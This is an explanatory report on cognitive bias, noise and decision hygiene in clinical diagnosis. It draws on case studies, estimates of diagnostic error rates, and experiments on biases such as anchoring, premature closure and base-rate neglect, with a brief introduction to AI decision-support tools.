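# Cognitive bias, noise and decision hygiene in clinical practice, and whether AI tools can reduce error

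## What do bias, noise and decision hygiene mean in medicine?

Clinical judgment means deciding what is wrong with a patient, which tests to order and what treatment to give. It can go wrong through bias, when clinicians' judgments err in the same direction, or through noise, when their judgments vary even though the same patient should get the same answer. Psychologists have studied bias for half a century. Noise got far less attention until 2021, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published the book *Noise*. They also proposed preventive procedures, which they called decision hygiene. Hospitals have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) tools that advise clinicians, check their work or take over part of it. Decision hygiene and AI tools might each reduce clinical error, but AI tools also introduce errors of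 their own.

### One patient with chest pain

The steps of a diagnosis are easier to see in a real case that went wrong. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who came into a Swiss hospital with diarrhoea, weight loss and blood in the stool. She took an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, because she had a history of extensive blood clots in her veins. Her doctors found a narrowing of the bowel, planned a procedure to widen it and paused the anticoagulant. Three days later she felt a sharp pain in her chest when she breathed in, and her blood oxygen level dropped.

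Psychologists distinguish two modes of thinking that doctors use. The fast mode, or System 1, is automatic and mostly unconscious, and matches what the doctor sees to patterns remembered from earlier patients. The slow mode, or System 2, is deliberate and weighs the evidence for each possibility step by step. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, calls this "dual-process" theory widely accepted. The fast mode relies on heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that reach an answer from a few cues. Doctors could hardly work without them, because working memory holds only about four or five items at a time and a hospital patient has many more findings than that. In this case, the patient became breathless and feverish and a blood marker of inflammation rose, a familiar pattern that led the team to suspect pneumonia.

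In slow thinking, a doctor works through the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the illness. For sharp chest pain with falling oxygen, the list would normally include pneumonia, a heart attack and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs). Tests then shorten the list. Her chest X-ray showed no sign of pneumonia, so the team ought to have suspected a clot more strongly, given her history and the paused drug. They decided to observe her. Later that day she fainted, and an emergency CT scan revealed clots in both lungs. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, the kind of drug she had stopped taking.

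Marx and colleagues attributed the delay to several failures, including a late scan, too little weight on her history and too much on another diagnosis. But they knew how the case ended, and the right answer looks more obvious to a reviewer who knows it. A medical record also can't show which mode of thinking a doctor was using.

### Bias and noise

In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, Kahneman and Sibony (2021) use a bathroom scale to explain bias and noise. Suppose you weigh 70 kg. A scale that reads 72 every morning is biased because its average error is 2 kg. A scale that reads 68, 71, 72 and 69 on four mornings is unbiased because its average error is zero, but it is noisy, so you can't trust any one reading. A scale that reads 70, 74, 71 and 73 is both biased and noisy.

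Noise is unwanted variation between clinicians' judgments of the same case. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the standard example: if two doctors give you different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. That holds when both diagnoses can't be true, but patients can have two illnesses at once (another of the Swiss patients had both a pulmonary embolism and an abdominal infection). Some variation is also welcome. Kahneman doesn't count it as noise when members of a team have different expertise and each judge a different part of the problem, as a surgeon and a radiologist might.

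The word "bias" has two meanings, which are often confused. Kahneman separates them in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak. In statistics, bias is the average error of a set of judgments, while in psychology it is a mechanism in a person's mind that pushes a judgment away from what the evidence supports. The psychological kind, called cognitive bias, does not always produce statistical bias.

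In an invented example, ten doctors each estimate the chance that a patient with chest pain has a pulmonary embolism, and the true figure for such patients is 30%.

- All ten fix on pneumonia too early and answer 10%. They share a cognitive bias, and the result is pure statistical bias: the average is 20 points too low, with no scatter at all.
- Five fix on pneumonia and answer 10%. The other five recently missed an embolism, now see clots everywhere, and answer 50%. The average is exactly right, so the statistical bias is zero, yet every doctor is 20 points off. Two cognitive biases have produced nothing but noise.
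- Five fix on pneumonia and answer 10%, while the other five get it right. The average is 10 points too low and the answers also scatter. A cognitive bias that only some clinicians have therefore produces noise, and usually some statistical bias as well.

Sibony became interested in noise while helping companies to fight bias, when he noticed that the effects of bias were often much more random than he had expected. The distinction between bias and noise matters in practice because someone who looks only for errors in the same direction will find nothing wrong with the second group of doctors. Both kinds of error count equally towards total error, which is why Kahneman regards the neglect of noise as a mistake.

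Noise is also harder to notice, because it exists only across a set of judgments. Reviewers can look at the Swiss patient's record and point to a diagnosis that got too much weight, but to see noise, a hospital would have to show her case to many doctors separately and compare their answers.

### Decision hygiene and debiasing

Debiasing is an attempt to counter a particular cognitive bias. A hospital might teach its doctors that people cling to their first diagnosis, or prompt them to name a second one when they are making a decision. In an interview with Thought Economics, Sunstein compares debiasing to taking medicine for a known complaint, because in both cases you have to know what is wrong before you can choose the remedy.

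Decision hygiene means using procedures that prevent errors of judgment without first identifying which error is at work. Kahneman compares it to washing your hands. "You don't know what germs you are killing," he says in the same interview, and if you wash successfully you never will. The book, as quoted in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, calls it "prevention against an unidentified enemy". Sibony admits that such work is thankless, since nobody gets praise for a mistake that did not happen. Because the prevented errors are never seen, you can tell whether a procedure works only by comparing many decisions made with and without it.

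Kahneman and his co-authors recommend several decision hygiene procedures. One is to collect independent judgments and average them. For example, a second doctor assesses a patient with chest pain without hearing the first doctor's opinion. Another is to break the problem into parts, assess each part on the facts, and delay the overall impression until the end. Kahneman says he wants to delay intuition, not abolish it. A third is to follow a guideline or a simple score, such as the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition on five signs.

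Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that decision hygiene almost certainly reduces bias too, because a person who works through the parts of a problem is less likely to jump to a conclusion. But that depends on the procedure. Averaging, he says elsewhere, is guaranteed to reduce noise but does not change bias. If all ten doctors answer 10%, their average is still 10%. Kahneman also called the book "premature" because it followed six or seven years' work on a subject that deserved twenty, so its recommendations are best read as proposals to test.

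### Four kinds of AI tool

Sibony adds that noise can also be removed by handing the judgment to a rule or an algorithm. Most medical AI leaves the judgment to the clinician and works as clinical decision support, meaning software that gives advice or warnings about a particular patient. Four kinds of tool are relevant to this report.

- Risk prediction models calculate from a patient's record the chance of some event, such as a dangerous infection in the next few hours.
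- Image readers look for signs of disease on X-rays, scans and other pictures, and mark or rank what they find.
- LLM advisers use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, to read a description of a case and reply in words, for instance with a differential diagnosis.
- Automatic note-writers turn the conversation between clinician and patient into a draft of the medical record.

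El Gharib, Jundi and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted human clinical reasoning in the ICU*, point out that one LLM can work on almost any task that involves language, whereas older medical AI tools mostly learned from narrow datasets and helped only in specific situations. They gave GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, the admission notes of a confused woman in intensive care. It recommended a lumbar puncture at the outset, about 48 hours before her doctors did one and found a bacterial infection. This is an illustration rather than a test of the tool, because the researchers examined only one case and already knew the answer.

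### How common and how harmful is diagnostic error?

The usual definition of diagnostic error comes from a 2015 report by the US National Academies. As *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (Yen, Epling and colleagues, 2026) reports it, an error occurs when clinicians do not explain a patient's health problem correctly and in good time, or do not tell the patient what they have found.

The best-known estimate of serious harm from diagnostic error is that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because clinicians miss a dangerous disease or recognise it late. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) started with the number of new US cases of major vascular diseases, infections and cancers, focusing on 15 diseases such as stroke, sepsis and lung cancer. It multiplied the cases by the share that clinicians miss or diagnose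 late, then by the share of those errors that ends in death or permanent disability. On average, 11.1% of patients suffered an error and 4.4% suffered serious harm. Earlier clinical studies had attributed about three-quarters of all serious harm from diagnostic error to these three groups of disease, so the team scaled up the total to include other diseases. The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000.

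The least reliable part of the estimate is the rate of harm per error. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, traced it to five studies with a combined 1,216 errors and 374 serious harms. The calculation applies that 30.8% rate to every disease, with an adjustment for severity. Two of the five studies asked doctors to recall an error, and people tend to remember the ones that ended badly. The main estimate also treats missed secondary diagnoses as being as harmful as missed main ones. Without secondary diagnoses the total falls to 549,000, which the critics think is nearer the truth, though they would say that errors "contributed to" these harms, not that they caused them. Their case is persuasive, and half a million is the safer figure. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) raises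 the estimate to about 909,000, but it does so by rescaling the earlier result with newer figures for patient visits, so the same objections apply. However, both figures leave out harm from treating people for diseases they do not have, which would raise the total.

Other researchers count errors directly by reading patients' records. In *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, Dalal, Plombon and colleagues had pairs of trained reviewers read 675 records from general medicine at a Boston teaching hospital. They deliberately included many patients who had died or gone to intensive care, then weighted the results to represent all 9,147 eligible cases. They estimate that 7.2% of patients suffered a harmful diagnostic error and 1.1% a severely harmful one. Newman-Toker calculates that the 1.1% rate across all US hospital admissions would mean 376,000 deaths and severe injuries a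 year. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 190,000 to 570,000, and one hospital may not resemble the rest. The Swiss reviewers found a higher rate, with errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%) and harm to 43 of those 52.

In both studies, deciding whether a colleague had made an error was itself a noisy judgment. Agreement between reviewers is measured with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.52 in Boston and 0.43 in Switzerland. The two Swiss reviewers both independently saw an error in only 18 patients, and most of the other cases were added to the count after discussion. Panels of senior doctors settled the disputes in both studies, which produced a firm final count but left doubt about what should count as an error.

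Estimates for emergency departments are even less reliable. A US government report suggested that they misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients a year, but *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that the report extrapolated this figure from four small studies, all from outside the United States. Critics made a similar complaint about an estimate that errors in emergency care cause up to 350,000 deaths and permanent disabilities. According to *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, the most important numbers behind that estimate came from three studies.

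For medicine as a whole, OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, late or wrong. Any such rate depends heavily on how error is defined. In Newman-Toker's example of cancer, studies can find errors in more than half of patients if they count delays of less than a month, but in fewer than a tenth if they count only delays beyond six months. Death and permanent disability are easier to agree on, though their cause is often disputed. Record reviews probably also miss many errors. At two hospitals, researchers who also followed patients forward in time and telephoned them found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as a search of the records had.

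Some of this harm is avoidable, and the best evidence comes from chest pain. Clinicians now miss only 1–2% of heart attacks, while in emergency departments they miss stroke about 11 times as often. Newman-Toker credits the low miss rate for heart attacks to better tests, standard chest pain protocols, and financial and regulatory pressure on hospitals. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the protocols, which are the closest of these to decision hygiene.

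Better judgment could not prevent every error in these totals. Judgment does matter, as Marx and colleagues found that doctors had failed to consider the right diagnosis, or considered it late, in 40 of their 52 patients with an error. But Yen and colleagues also list poor access to care, bad handovers between teams and poor communication as contributing factors. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some clinics could not tell patients about abnormal results because the patients had moved and left no new address. That is a diagnostic error under the National Academies' definition, even if every clinician read the results correctly.

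## What kinds of reasoning error do clinicians make?

A diagnosis can be wrong even when nobody reasoned badly. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber and colleagues (2005) studied 100 diagnostic errors by reading the records and, where possible, interviewing the doctors. They divided the causes into three groups, which Marx and colleagues still used in 2026.

- No-fault errors happen when a disease causes no symptoms or looks like something else, or when the patient gives misleading information.
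- System errors come from the organisation, for example through faulty equipment, slow procedures or poor communication between teams.
- Cognitive errors come from the clinician's own knowledge, information gathering or reasoning.

Seven of the 100 cases were purely no-fault. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 and system factors to 65, so 46 cases involved both. The sample came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, and 90 of the patients had suffered injury or death. These figures therefore apply to errors that somebody noticed, most of which were harmful.

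"Cognitive error" is a wider term than "cognitive bias", though some researchers treat them as the same, as in *The development and validation of the clinicians' awareness towards cognitive errors (CATChES)*. A doctor who misses a disease because they have never heard of it makes a cognitive error without any bias. Graber and colleagues found that lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause and that most cognitive errors arose when doctors put the information together. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) give knowledge a bigger role in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, saying that misleading details stop causing errors when doctors know which findings separate two similar diseases. Both could be right, because a doctor may know a lot about each disease and still not know how to tell them apart, and a reviewer might well record that as bad reasoning.

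### Gathering information and forming hypotheses

Reasoning can go wrong while a clinician gathers information, forms hypotheses, weighs the evidence or decides to stop. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a case with errors at every stage. The woman came to an emergency department with a cough, worsening breathlessness and weight loss. She spoke only Spanish, and her son gave her history without an interpreter. Her doctors treated her for heart failure for three days, but she had tuberculosis. She died about two weeks after starting treatment for it.

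The framing effect means that a judgment depends on how information is presented. The emergency doctor handed the woman over as a patient with worsening heart failure, although nobody had confirmed that she had ever had it. The night doctor, who had six other patients to admit, therefore started from a diagnosis when they should have started from a symptom. Framing can also affect treatment. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, repeat a well-known example: a 90% chance of surviving an operation sounds more reassuring than a 10% chance of dying.

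Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports the current hypothesis and to give it too much weight. A doctor who suspects heart failure might ask about swollen ankles but not about night sweats, which are common in tuberculosis. The bias can also affect how doctors weigh findings they already have. The woman's team relied on a blood marker and a chest X-ray that fitted heart failure, and disregarded her weight loss, which didn't fit.

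When clinicians form hypotheses, availability bias leads them to judge a disease likely because examples come easily to mind. Awanzo and Thompson give the example of an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, which can feel like a heart attack. A doctor who often treats heart attacks may mistake the tear for a heart attack, while a doctor who once missed a tear may suspect tears too often. The bias can therefore also create noise, because the two doctors may diagnose the same patient differently.

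Representativeness means judging how likely a diagnosis is by how closely the patient resembles a typical case. Pain in the lower right belly with nausea and vomiting resembles appendicitis, and often is. The shortcut fails when a common disease looks unusual, such as a heart attack that causes nausea but no chest pain. It also fails when a rare disease looks like a common one.

### Weighing the evidence

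Anchoring means fixing on an early piece of information and adjusting too little when new facts arrive. The woman with tuberculosis did not improve on a drug that removes excess fluid, which should have made heart failure seem less likely, but her senior doctor kept that diagnosis.

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a symptom or test. For example, doctors use a blood test called the D-dimer when they suspect a pulmonary embolism. Suppose, for illustration, that it is positive in 95% of patients who have an embolism and 50% of those who don't, and that 4% of the patients tested have one. Among 1,000 patients, 38 of the 40 with an embolism would test positive, as would 480 of the 960 without one. Only about 7% of patients with a positive result would therefore have an embolism, but a doctor who remembers the 95% may feel almost certain of a clot.

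- 40 have an embolism, and 38 of these test positive.
- 960 have no embolism, and 480 of these test positive anyway.

Of the 518 patients with a positive result, only 38 have an embolism, which is about 7%. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula. The chance of disease after a positive test is the share of all patients who are ill and test positive, divided by the share of all patients who test positive:

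P(embolism, given a positive test) = (0.95 × 0.04) ÷ (0.95 × 0.04 + 0.50 × 0.96) ≈ 0.07

The 4% is the base rate. If it were 40%, as it might be in patients with several signs of a clot, the same positive result would mean a 56% chance of embolism. In the low-risk group, a negative result is far more informative, because only 2 of the 482 patients who test negative have a clot. People find such problems easier with counts of patients than with percentages, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*.

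### Stopping too soon

Premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives, was the most common single cause of error that Graber and colleagues found. Researchers had usually inferred it from the final mistake, but Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it directly by timing 58 medical students as they read 12 written cases. Some versions contained a distracting detail, such as past prostate cancer in a man whose real problem was a scarred liver. Students would be expected to read more slowly if the detail made them weigh two diagnoses against each other, and faster if it made them settle on one.

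The students read faster when the detail came at the start, taking 0.44 seconds per word compared with 0.49 without it. Their average accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11, where 1 means every diagnosis was fully correct. When the detail came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 but reading speed did not clearly change. This pattern fits premature closure, though the researchers accept that students who read on only to confirm their first idea might also speed up. The researchers had also told the students to work fast and said that first impressions are often correct, which may have exaggerated the effect.

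Overconfidence means trusting your own judgment more than its accuracy justifies, and it can lead clinicians to stop searching for a diagnosis too early. Experience does not necessarily correct it. In a simulation that Awanzo and Thompson describe, experienced critical care nurses were overconfident about identifying patients at risk, while nursing students were underconfident.

Deference to authority, sometimes called blind obedience, means giving too much weight to a senior colleague, a specialist or a test result. Deferring to a machine in this way is called automation bias. On the third day, two junior doctors suggested that the woman might have a lung disease. The senior doctor dismissed the idea, and they did not raise it again.

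System failures made these errors harder to correct. A heart scan from the first day, which turned out to be normal, got lost in a cardiologist's queue. The woman's old medication lists arrived only on the fourth day. They included infliximab, a drug that suppresses the immune system and so makes tuberculosis more likely. If the team had known either fact on the first day, they would probably have considered other diseases sooner.

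### Why the lists of biases overlap

*Clarifying the muddle* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2026) reports that researchers have identified more than a hundred cognitive biases in medicine. Awanzo and Thompson found 28 in 16 articles on critical care. A longer list does not necessarily cover more kinds of mistake, because the labels describe different aspects of the same event. For example, one mistake can involve "framing" (how information reached the doctor), "anchoring" (what the doctor did with it) and "premature closure" (the result).

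In the tuberculosis case, the patient's first problem list named only heart failure. Mull and colleagues use that list to illustrate both anchoring and diagnostic momentum, in which a diagnosis becomes harder to question as it passes from one clinician to the next. They also use the senior doctor's dismissal of the junior doctors to illustrate overconfidence and blind obedience.

Some definitions also overlap. Greengrass defines representativeness partly as failing to account for how common a disease is, which is base-rate neglect. Awanzo and Thompson say premature closure can come from anchoring on early impressions. Al Essa and colleagues regard premature closure as a consequence of doctors' confidence in an early wrong idea, rather than as a bias.

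Sorting errors by stage makes them easier to follow, but the same bias can occur at more than one stage. In *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, researchers asked students to think aloud during a simulation and found anchoring at every stage of their reasoning. Slow, analytic thinking did not keep the students free of bias. About three-quarters of all the biases occurred during slow thinking, mainly because the students did far more of it, and the rate per statement was 3.0%, compared with 4.2% in fast thinking.

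Loose labels also make it hard to say how common any one bias is. Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, compared the three studies that covered the most biases and found that the reported frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%. That gap may partly reflect real differences between the tasks studied, which included simulated anaesthetic emergencies and the diagnosis of skin samples.

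### When shortcuts are useful

Many position papers and guidelines recommend reducing cognitive biases wherever they occur. Amoretti and Lalumera argue that this advice is too sweeping, because the same mental shortcut can help in one setting and harm in another. They ask whether a shortcut tends to produce a true conclusion, a useful action or neither.

Some shortcuts are reliable in a "safe" environment, where diseases follow stable patterns, unusual cases are rare, tests work, records are complete and patients tell the truth. During a flu epidemic, a doctor who thinks of flu first will often be right. But when COVID-19 first appeared, the same habit led doctors to mistake it for flu. Anchoring can also be reliable if the first piece of information is a test result that points strongly to one disease.

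Urgency can justify other shortcuts even when the conclusion may be false. If a doctor suspects a heart attack, it can be right to act before ruling out every alternative, because delay may kill the patient. Amoretti and Lalumera also defend giving a broad-spectrum antibiotic to a patient with two days of ear pain and fever, although these symptoms do not prove a bacterial infection. This example is weaker because it assumes that unnecessary treatment does little harm. Overuse of antibiotics encourages resistance, which harms later patients. *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* (Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2009) cites a study of Pittsburgh schoolchildren in which 48% of one group of throat bacteria were resistant to macrolides, a common family of antibiotics.

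Amoretti and Lalumera find no defence for base-rate neglect, overconfidence or blind obedience, which they say lead to neither truth nor useful action. But the line between these errors and defensible reasoning is not always clear. They accept that representativeness can be reliable, yet Greengrass's definition of it includes base-rate neglect. Deference tends to look blind only when the authority turns out to be wrong. If the senior doctor had been right about heart failure, few people would have criticised the junior doctors for deferring.

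Amoretti and Lalumera acknowledge that the same way of thinking can fall into different categories in different settings. Doctors have difficulty knowing which setting applies, because an unusual case often looks ordinary at first. The taxonomy is therefore more useful to hospital managers, who can make the setting safer by improving staffing and communication. Amoretti and Lalumera recommend such changes alongside better training.

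### A simple rule for chest pain

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends simple rules more strongly, arguing that they can be more accurate than methods that use more information. He and his co-authors give the example of a rural Michigan hospital, where doctors had to decide whether patients with suspected heart trouble needed the coronary care unit or an ordinary bed with monitoring. The doctors sent about 90% to the unit, but only 25% of the patients admitted there had a heart attack. Researchers first gave the doctors a chart of about 50 probabilities to use with a pocket calculator. Many doctors disliked it, so two of the researchers, Green and Mehr, devised a short series of questions.

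1. Does the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, show a particular change called an ST segment change? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, use an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of several other warning signs? If so, choose the coronary care unit, and otherwise an ordinary bed.

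This is a fast-and-frugal tree, a rule made up of a few questions, answered in a fixed order until one answer settles the decision. Wegwarth and colleagues report that, among patients who went on to have heart attacks, the tree sent more to the unit than the chart did, with comparatively few false alarms. The doctors' unaided judgment had done no better than chance.

Ignoring information can improve accuracy by reducing overfitting. A formula with many inputs can match accidental features of the patients it was built on that may not recur in other patients. The chart came from several thousand patients in New England, so some of its 50 probabilities might not have held in Michigan. A rule that uses only the strongest signs is less prone to this problem. But a rule can also use too little information, and Wegwarth and colleagues accept that there is no general principle for deciding in advance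 how much to ignore.

The evidence from the hospital is limited. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) included only 89 patients from the year when the chart was tested. Doctors used the unit no differently in weeks with the chart than in weeks without it. Use of the unit had already fallen sharply at least six months earlier, after a talk that explained the chart. Green and Mehr suggest that the doctors had learned which signs to look for and no longer needed the probabilities.

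The tree also only helps clinicians decide where to put a patient with suspected heart trouble. It cannot identify a pulmonary embolism or a torn artery. *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* argues that chest pain has too many possible causes for a single approach to suit every patient. The tree is closer to decision hygiene than to intuition, because researchers chose the questions, wrote them down and compared the results. Its success therefore doesn't justify trusting intuition, which had performed badly at the same hospital.

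### A delayed diagnosis, step by step

*Breaking Bias* (Brown, Nazeer and colleagues, 2023) describes a 27-year-old woman who came to an emergency department in Jersey with breathlessness and a sudden, sharp pain on the left side of her chest. Her pulse and oxygen level were normal. She had a pneumothorax, a partial collapse of the lung caused by air leaking into the space around it.

The emergency doctor saw the patient's ECG before meeting her and noticed a pattern that can mean fluid around the heart. The patient said the pain eased when she sat forward, which fitted inflammation of the sac around the heart. An ultrasound scan showed neither fluid nor inflammation, so the doctor considered pulmonary embolism next. A D-dimer test was positive. The team gave her an anticoagulant, admitted her and planned a CT scan for the next day. By morning a radiologist had reported a collapsed lung on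 her first chest X-ray, which two teams had looked at without noticing the collapse.

Brown and colleagues include the treating clinician's account of the biases involved, which the clinician wrote already knowing the answer. The table lists their labels alongside other explanations that fit the same facts.

| What happened | Label in Brown and colleagues | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor read the ECG first, then questioned the patient with heart disease in mind | Framing | Anchoring |
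| The ultrasound images were unexpectedly poor, and the doctor did not pursue the reason | Confirmation bias | Premature closure |
| The emergency doctor read the X-ray as normal | None | Limited skill in reading X-rays, or a simple oversight |
| The doctor took the positive D-dimer as support for an embolism | None | Base-rate neglect, if the doctor gave it too much weight |
| The medical team looked at the X-ray again and still missed the collapsed lung | Diagnostic momentum | Deference to the first team |

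Framing and anchoring fit the published account of the first event equally well. The doctor received the ECG without any information about the patient, which is framing, and the doctor's first impression then shaped the questions, which is anchoring.

Premature closure describes the error with the ultrasound scan better than confirmation bias does, because the doctor stopped investigating the chest once the scan had answered the question about the heart. The doctor abandoned the original idea when the scan disproved it, but overlooked a clue to a disease that nobody had yet considered: air around a lung can spoil the images.

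Starting the anticoagulant before the CT scan is easier to defend. An untreated embolism can kill, so urgency could justify this shortcut despite the risk of bleeding. Another shortcut, comparing the woman with a textbook case, might have helped a doctor think of a collapsed lung sooner, because she was tall and slender, a typical build for people whose lung collapses without an injury.

The case involved two system factors: the shift was busy, with frequent interruptions, and hospitals can rarely get a radiologist's report in time to guide early treatment. The radiologist who found the collapsed lung had only a short note of the patient's symptoms, with no mention of what the other doctors suspected. Reading an X-ray independently in this way is a form of decision hygiene, and it may have helped. But radiologists are also better at reading X-rays than most other doctors, and we can't tell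 from one case whether independence or skill made the difference.

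## How good is the evidence that biases cause wrong diagnoses?

The clinician in the Jersey case named the biases after learning that the patient had a collapsed lung. Much of the evidence that biases cause wrong diagnoses has the same weakness, because it comes from people looking back at a known error and inferring how the doctor was thinking. Other researchers have tried to create biases in experiments or searched hospital records for their effects. Their work gives good reason to believe that biases affect doctors' decisions, but it doesn't show what share of wrong diagnoses biases cause.

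### The 28% figure

Writers on diagnostic error often say that cognitive factors alone account for 28% of errors. The figure comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, the 2005 review of 100 cases by Graber and colleagues, and leaves out the 46 cases that had both cognitive and system causes. Amoretti and Lalumera repeated it in 2026, citing the National Academies report and adding that it comes from earlier studies. Papers that quote the figure sometimes omit the mixed cases. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, for example, gives the shares as 7% no-fault, 19% system-related and 28% cognitive, which add up to only 54%.

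Graber and colleagues did not measure the share of errors caused by bias, which could be higher or lower than 28%. Bias may have contributed to many of the 46 mixed cases, which would raise the share. But their cognitive group also included cases where doctors misperceived a finding or lacked knowledge, which would lower it.

Other case reviews differ on the causes. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* examined 181 diagnostic errors in outpatient care that had led to malpractice claims. Reviewers found a failure of judgment in 79% of them, a lapse of vigilance or memory in 59% and a lack of knowledge in 48%. Graber and colleagues, by contrast, had called faulty knowledge uncommon. The typical error had three contributing factors. The reviewers knew how each lawsuit had ended, and their decisions about what counted as an error were only moderately reliable.

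Marx and colleagues avoided the problem of labelling biases by recording what doctors had failed to do. Besides the 40 patients whose doctors had not properly considered the right diagnosis, they found that 31 of the 52 did not get the appropriate tests and 30 had doctors who did not act on important examination findings. But we can't tell from these failures what caused them. A doctor may overlook an embolism because they fixed on pneumonia or because they never learned how varied the signs of an embolism can be, and the medical record would look the same.

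### Hindsight and the labelling of biases

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. It also makes the reasoning that led to a wrong answer look worse. A reviewer who knows that the patient had a clot will notice every moment when the doctor could have suspected one.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how strongly knowing a case's outcome affects the search for biases. They gave 37 physicians eight written accounts of how a doctor had investigated a patient and asked which biases from a list were present. Half of the accounts ended by implying that the doctor's diagnosis was right, and half that it was wrong. The cases were ambiguous, so either ending was believable.

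The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also couldn't agree on which biases were present, and kappa for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, hardly better than chance. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members are more likely than most doctors to know the names of the biases.

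Agreement might be better in cases where the mistake is more obvious. Even so, the result casts serious doubt on any count of named biases in known errors. For example, one registry study in the review by Awanzo and Thompson found confirmation bias in 55.6% of patients who needed transfer to intensive care soon after admission to an ordinary ward in 2020. Without a similar review of patients who did well, we can't tell whether confirmation bias was more common among those who got worse. The same objection applies to Graber and colleagues, who studied only errors.

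### Experiments that create a bias

An experiment can avoid hindsight by creating the bias first and then measuring errors. The best-known method comes from the medical education researcher Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues, who study availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) describe a version of this method in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*.

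1. Researchers randomly divide junior doctors into two groups and show each group six vignettes, which are written patient cases used to test judgment. Each vignette comes with a provisional diagnosis, which the doctors evaluate.
2. Two of the six are meant to create the bias. One group sees a case of pneumonia and a case of excess carbon dioxide in the blood, while the other sees a lymphoma and a blocked bowel.
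3. Both groups then diagnose the same eight new cases. Half of these resemble the first group's two biasing cases and half resemble the second group's, but the correct diagnoses are different.

Each group therefore acts as the other's control. If doctors who have just seen a case of pneumonia wrongly diagnose it more often than doctors who have not, the earlier case must be the cause, because doctors were randomly assigned to see it or not.

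Mamede and colleagues found availability bias in 2010 among 36 junior doctors in the Netherlands. But when Staal and colleagues tried the method on 117 junior doctors, the earlier cases had no significant effect on errors. The bias may still be real, but if researchers can't reliably produce it on purpose, it may not be a leading cause of error on a busy ward. In the newest experiment, Al Essa and colleagues lowered medical students' accuracy by adding a distracting detail. The effect was larger, but the students had little clinical experience.

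Saposnik and colleagues reviewed the wider literature up to 2015 and found 20 studies with 6,810 physicians. The studies linked biases and personality traits to diagnostic inaccuracies in 36.5% to 77% of case scenarios. These percentages come mostly from test cases, including written cases in 14 of the studies, so they can't be applied to ordinary practice. The reviewers rated 12 of the 20 studies as low quality and only one as high. Only two examined what happened to patients. One of those linked complications to tolerance of ambiguity, which is a personality trait rather than a cognitive bias.

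*The management of bias and noise in public sector decision-making* (Belle, Cantarelli and Wang, 2024) reports the largest recent set of experiments, six online studies of prescribing with 2,647 doctors in one Italian region. Doctors imagined they had just seen a patient and were unsure about a test, a drug or an antibiotic. In five experiments they gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would prescribe it, and in the sixth they chose between drugs. The researchers randomly varied one detail at a time.

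| What the researchers varied | Effect on prescribing |
|---|---|
| A drug company representative suggested the drug, instead of a colleague | 10 points lower |
| The doctor had usually ordered the test in similar cases, or had usually not ordered it | 9 points higher, or 9 points lower, than with no such information |
| The doctor had to type a reason for ordering the test | 13 points higher |
| A reminder of deaths from antibiotic resistance, or of money lost through inappropriate prescribing | About 6 points lower in each case |
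| "90% chance that the drug works" instead of "10% chance that it does not" | 11 points higher |
| A third drug, worse than one of the two on offer in both efficacy and side effects | Odds of choosing the better of those two similar drugs about four times as high |

The last two results are the clearest evidence of bias, because a 90% chance of success is the same as a 10% chance of failure, and an inferior third drug gives no reason to change your mind about the first two. The other results are harder to interpret. A doctor may have good reason to distrust a sales representative, and deaths from resistance are a legitimate reason to prescribe fewer antibiotics. Belle and colleagues attribute the effect of typing a reason to confirmation bias, but they did not observe whether doctors looked for supporting evidence.

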